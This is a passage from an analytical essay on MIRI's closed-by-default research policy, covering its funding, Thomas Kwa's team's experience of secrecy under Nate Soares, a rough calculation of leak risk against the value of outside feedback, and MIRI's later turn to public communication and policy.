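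An outside reader would have been one more person who might reveal MIRI's research, and MIRI would probably have chosen someone sympathetic. But the reader could have confirmed that the research existed and that competent people were doing it, though not that it would succeed. They could also have told MIRI's staff whether the precautions seemed sensible. *Occupational Infohazards* complains that the secrecy hid the information people needed to judge whether it was necessary, which was as much a problem for employees as for donors.

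MIRI raised enough money to keep operating without public assurance of this kind. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI reported for 2020. MIRI doesn't say whether the foundation had seen any of the closed research. In December 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had during past fundraisers (MIRI 2024). Soares may have been right to fear that secrecy would make it harder to raise money, but the effect wasn't crippling. Secrecy did leave MIRI dependent on the judgement of a few large funders.

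The question came up again in the EA Forum thread on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, where a reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested listing the hours worked, the type of project and whether it was still going. This would have given donors some information without revealing any ideas. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that MIRI didn't publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. He accepted that donors who wanted a specific product should give MIRI less.

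Speaking for himself, Sabien also called a big research push in "2020/2021" the right bet but said it produced "(essentially) nothing". His dates don't quite match those of the project that Soares described in December 2020 as having largely failed, so he may have meant a later attempt or misremembered. If he meant the same project, his remark makes it less likely that MIRI was withholding important results. It doesn't show that donors in 2019 should have known this.

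### Kwa's account of a later project

The most detailed account of how secrecy affected day-to-day research concerns a small team that Soares advised from September 2022. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), records a discussion of the team between Kwa, who was one of its researchers, two LessWrong users and several of his teammates. The team first studied why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its alignment does, and later studied how an idealized goal-directed mind would think. Soares met with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six.

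The whole team was inside one "info bubble", so the secrecy was mostly towards outsiders. As Kwa understood the rule, the researchers could share their own ideas as they saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share his. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. He thought the team could do good work without those ideas if its members were good at research, and that its chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

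Soares worried more about spreading a way of thinking than about any particular result. According to Kwa, the theory was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that was good for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, the mindset would spread through the field and eventually reach OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development.

This made the rule very hard to apply. The point of the project was to learn to think like Soares, so almost any idea the researchers had might have come partly from his. Before sharing one, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it drew on. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything and was "pretty bad".

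Soares later gave a different account of the agreement. He said he had made it with Vivek Hebbar, the teammate who had asked him to mentor the group, and that the others owed their privacy obligations to Hebbar and Hebbar's best judgement, not to him. He had tried several times to tell the whole team this but thought he might not have got it across. A team member also corrected an earlier comment that had made Soares's condition sound absolute, saying that Soares had demanded privacy for his ideas in only a couple of cases, but that in practice the team preferred to ask him.

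Here, as with the 2017 rule about colleagues' projects, Soares describes the arrangement as looser than the people working under it understood it to be. He may tend to remember his rules as milder than they were, or junior researchers may tend to hear an executive's caution as a prohibition. For Kwa's project, the correction favours the second explanation because it comes from the team itself. In either case, the researchers worked under the stricter version. A written agreement of about a page would probably have prevented the confusion.

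By September 2023, Kwa thought the team had been too cautious, because it had never had enough evidence for the theory about the spreading mindset, and because a team that was stuck was unlikely to have dangerous ideas but badly needed advice. He also thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked in public until it started getting impressive results, then gone private. The researchers finally spoke to an outside colleague, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa says he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely.

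This is the clearest example of secrecy wasting a researcher's time at MIRI, but Kwa gives several other reasons for the disappointing results. The researchers were inexperienced, lacked concrete problems, and found Soares hard to communicate with. Peter Barnett, another member of the team, thought they had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. More frequent meetings might have fixed that without revealing anything outside the bubble. Soares said he had been reluctant from the start to give the project much attention and had agreed to occasional mentoring as a compromise.

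Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the security rules basically reasonable. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He arrived late, after Soares's mentoring had improved, so he may have seen the arrangement at its best. Still, his experience shows that the rules did not burden everyone equally. Kwa's career also continued after the year of closed work. According to his METR staff profile, *Thomas Kwa*, he went on to research how to interpret AI systems and then joined METR, which measures what such systems can do.

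The dialogue also contains some second-hand evidence about secrecy between colleagues. Bird Concept had heard past MIRI employees complain of something like the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, and imagined that building a component without knowing its eventual purpose would be tricky. Kwa had heard similar things from past employees, though his own team didn't work that way. Neither says when this happened. Their accounts make it more likely that Taylor wasn't the only person at MIRI who found such rules a problem, but the complaint here is mostly that the rules got in the way of the work.

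A commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people in important ways, and that a few people felt the norms had harmed them. The commenter doesn't name these people or say whether the norms hurt their work, their mental health or both. Taylor could be one of them, so the comment isn't independent support for her account. The commenter thought that anyone who disliked the terms could decline to work with Soares or Yudkowsky. That is a reasonable answer for people who understand the terms, but Kwa's team misunderstood them even after starting work.

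### How much risk did the secrecy remove?

In the comments on the dialogue, a member of the team gave what they called very rough numbers for how dangerous it would have been to share the ideas. They put the chance that the mindset would be useful for building AI at 15 per cent. In that case, the mindset would have about a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50 per cent chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing.

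The chance of a harmful leak is the first probability multiplied by the second. For a careful team, 0.15 × 0.15 gives about 2 per cent, and for a talkative one, 0.15 × 0.5 gives 7.5 per cent. Secrecy therefore reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points. The team member had earlier been more confident in some of the methods and would have put their chance of being useful at 45 per cent. The table includes this figure. It also includes 1 per cent, because the team member thought it was hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance in such cases.

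| Chance that the ideas help build AI | Risk of a harmful leak if careful | Risk if discussed widely | Risk removed by secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.35 points |
| 15% | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |
| 45% | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |

Whether closed research was worth it depends on how much outside feedback would have helped. Suppose the project's success would do as much good as a leak would do harm. Wide discussion would then have been worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 5.25 percentage points. If the team had a 3 per cent chance of success on its own, discussion would have had to raise that to more than 8.25 per cent, nearly three times as high. On the earlier estimate, it would have had to raise it to more than 18.75 per cent, over six times as high. Feedback rarely helps an inexperienced team that much, so the team's caution made sense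 if it believed these numbers.

But the two outcomes may not matter equally. If a success would do ten times as much good as a leak would do harm, feedback would need to add only about half a percentage point to the chance of success, or about 1.6 points on the earlier estimate. A leak here means only that the ideas help somebody build AI, which might bring AGI forward by a few weeks or several years. Nobody in the thread says which, and the size of that speedup matters more than the difference between 15 and 45 per cent.

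The calculation also leaves out the benefit Kwa describes. The outside colleague gave Kwa good reasons to leave the project, rather than making it more likely to succeed. On the 15 per cent estimate, there is an 85 per cent chance that the ideas are no use for building AI, in which case sharing them does no harm of this kind. A critic who then persuaded five researchers to stop six months earlier would save two and a half years of researchers' time. People who think alignment researchers are scarce and AGI is near should value that time highly.

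The team could also have consulted just one careful reviewer. If that had raised the chance of the mindset spreading from 15 to 17 per cent, it would have added 0.3 percentage points of risk, or 0.9 on the earlier estimate. The two-point increase is my guess, but consulting someone early would have been a bad idea only if that guess were very wrong. On these numbers, Kwa's team had some reason to be reluctant to discuss its ideas throughout the field, but not enough reason to wait a year before asking for a serious outside opinion.

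They also suggest that a team should become more open as its hopes fade. In the dialogue, Kwa proposed nearly the reverse, starting in public and closing the project once it had impressive results. With his approach, a team gets criticism when it is most likely to be going wrong, but it can't take back what it has already shared. Starting closed avoids that problem, provided somebody regularly checks whether the ideas still look dangerous.

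Soares thought people were exaggerating what he believed. He considered it possible that he had ideas that could speed up capabilities, but he was not confident that any of them worked. This fits the small percentages in the calculation. But the team member said that Soares trusted his own judgement more than any argument the team could construct to explain it, and that this had distorted their attempts to discuss the danger. The researchers also had not seen most of the ideas whose danger they were trying to estimate.

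### What MIRI changed

MIRI became more open about its views on strategy before it changed its main purpose. From late 2021 it published dialogues with other people working on AI risk, along with essays explaining why its researchers thought the situation was so dire. MIRI later judged that these helped people understand its outlook, but Kwa thought the dialogues had failed to resolve many disagreements. The dialogues let outsiders argue with MIRI's leaders about the future of AI, but they didn't reveal the results of the closed research.

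The change is most obvious for AI timelines, because Taylor says people around MIRI had discouraged her from publishing a blog post about them. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported a poll that most of its researchers had taken the previous autumn. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 years. Taylor had felt guilty for wanting to discuss this sort of information, though publishing it was less daring in 2024 than it would have been in 2017, because ChatGPT had already made AGI a common topic.

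By then MIRI's top priority had become broad public communication and policy change, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had lost hope that anybody would solve alignment in time and gained some hope that governments might agree to halt the development of more powerful AI. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive to its warnings than it expected. These reasons don't include any finding that secrecy had failed, though a group that wants to influence governments has to explain itself in public.

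MIRI continued some technical research, and said in its January 2024 update that it was expanding the research team, partly to communicate its results better. In the 2025 fundraiser thread, Sabien said MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" because it feared accelerating progress towards superhuman AI. He didn't say whether the policy was still in force. The recent outputs he mentioned, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares and the work of a technical governance team, were public. So by 2025 the policy presumably affected much less of MIRI's work, even if it had never formally ended.

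MIRI did not give staff wellbeing as a reason for any of these changes. It came closest in 2020, when it was considering leaving Berkeley. It said that a particularly large factor was whether researchers expected to feel comfortable with the location, living situation and work arrangements, because comfort generally improves research. It also mentioned unspecified disadvantages of the local culture, but didn't connect any of this with secrecy. The 2024 strategy update, published more than two years after Taylor's posts, explains the new direction entirely by the prospects for alignment research and public policy. MIRI's leaders may have discussed the posts privately and changed how they treated their staff, but their public explanations give no sign of it.
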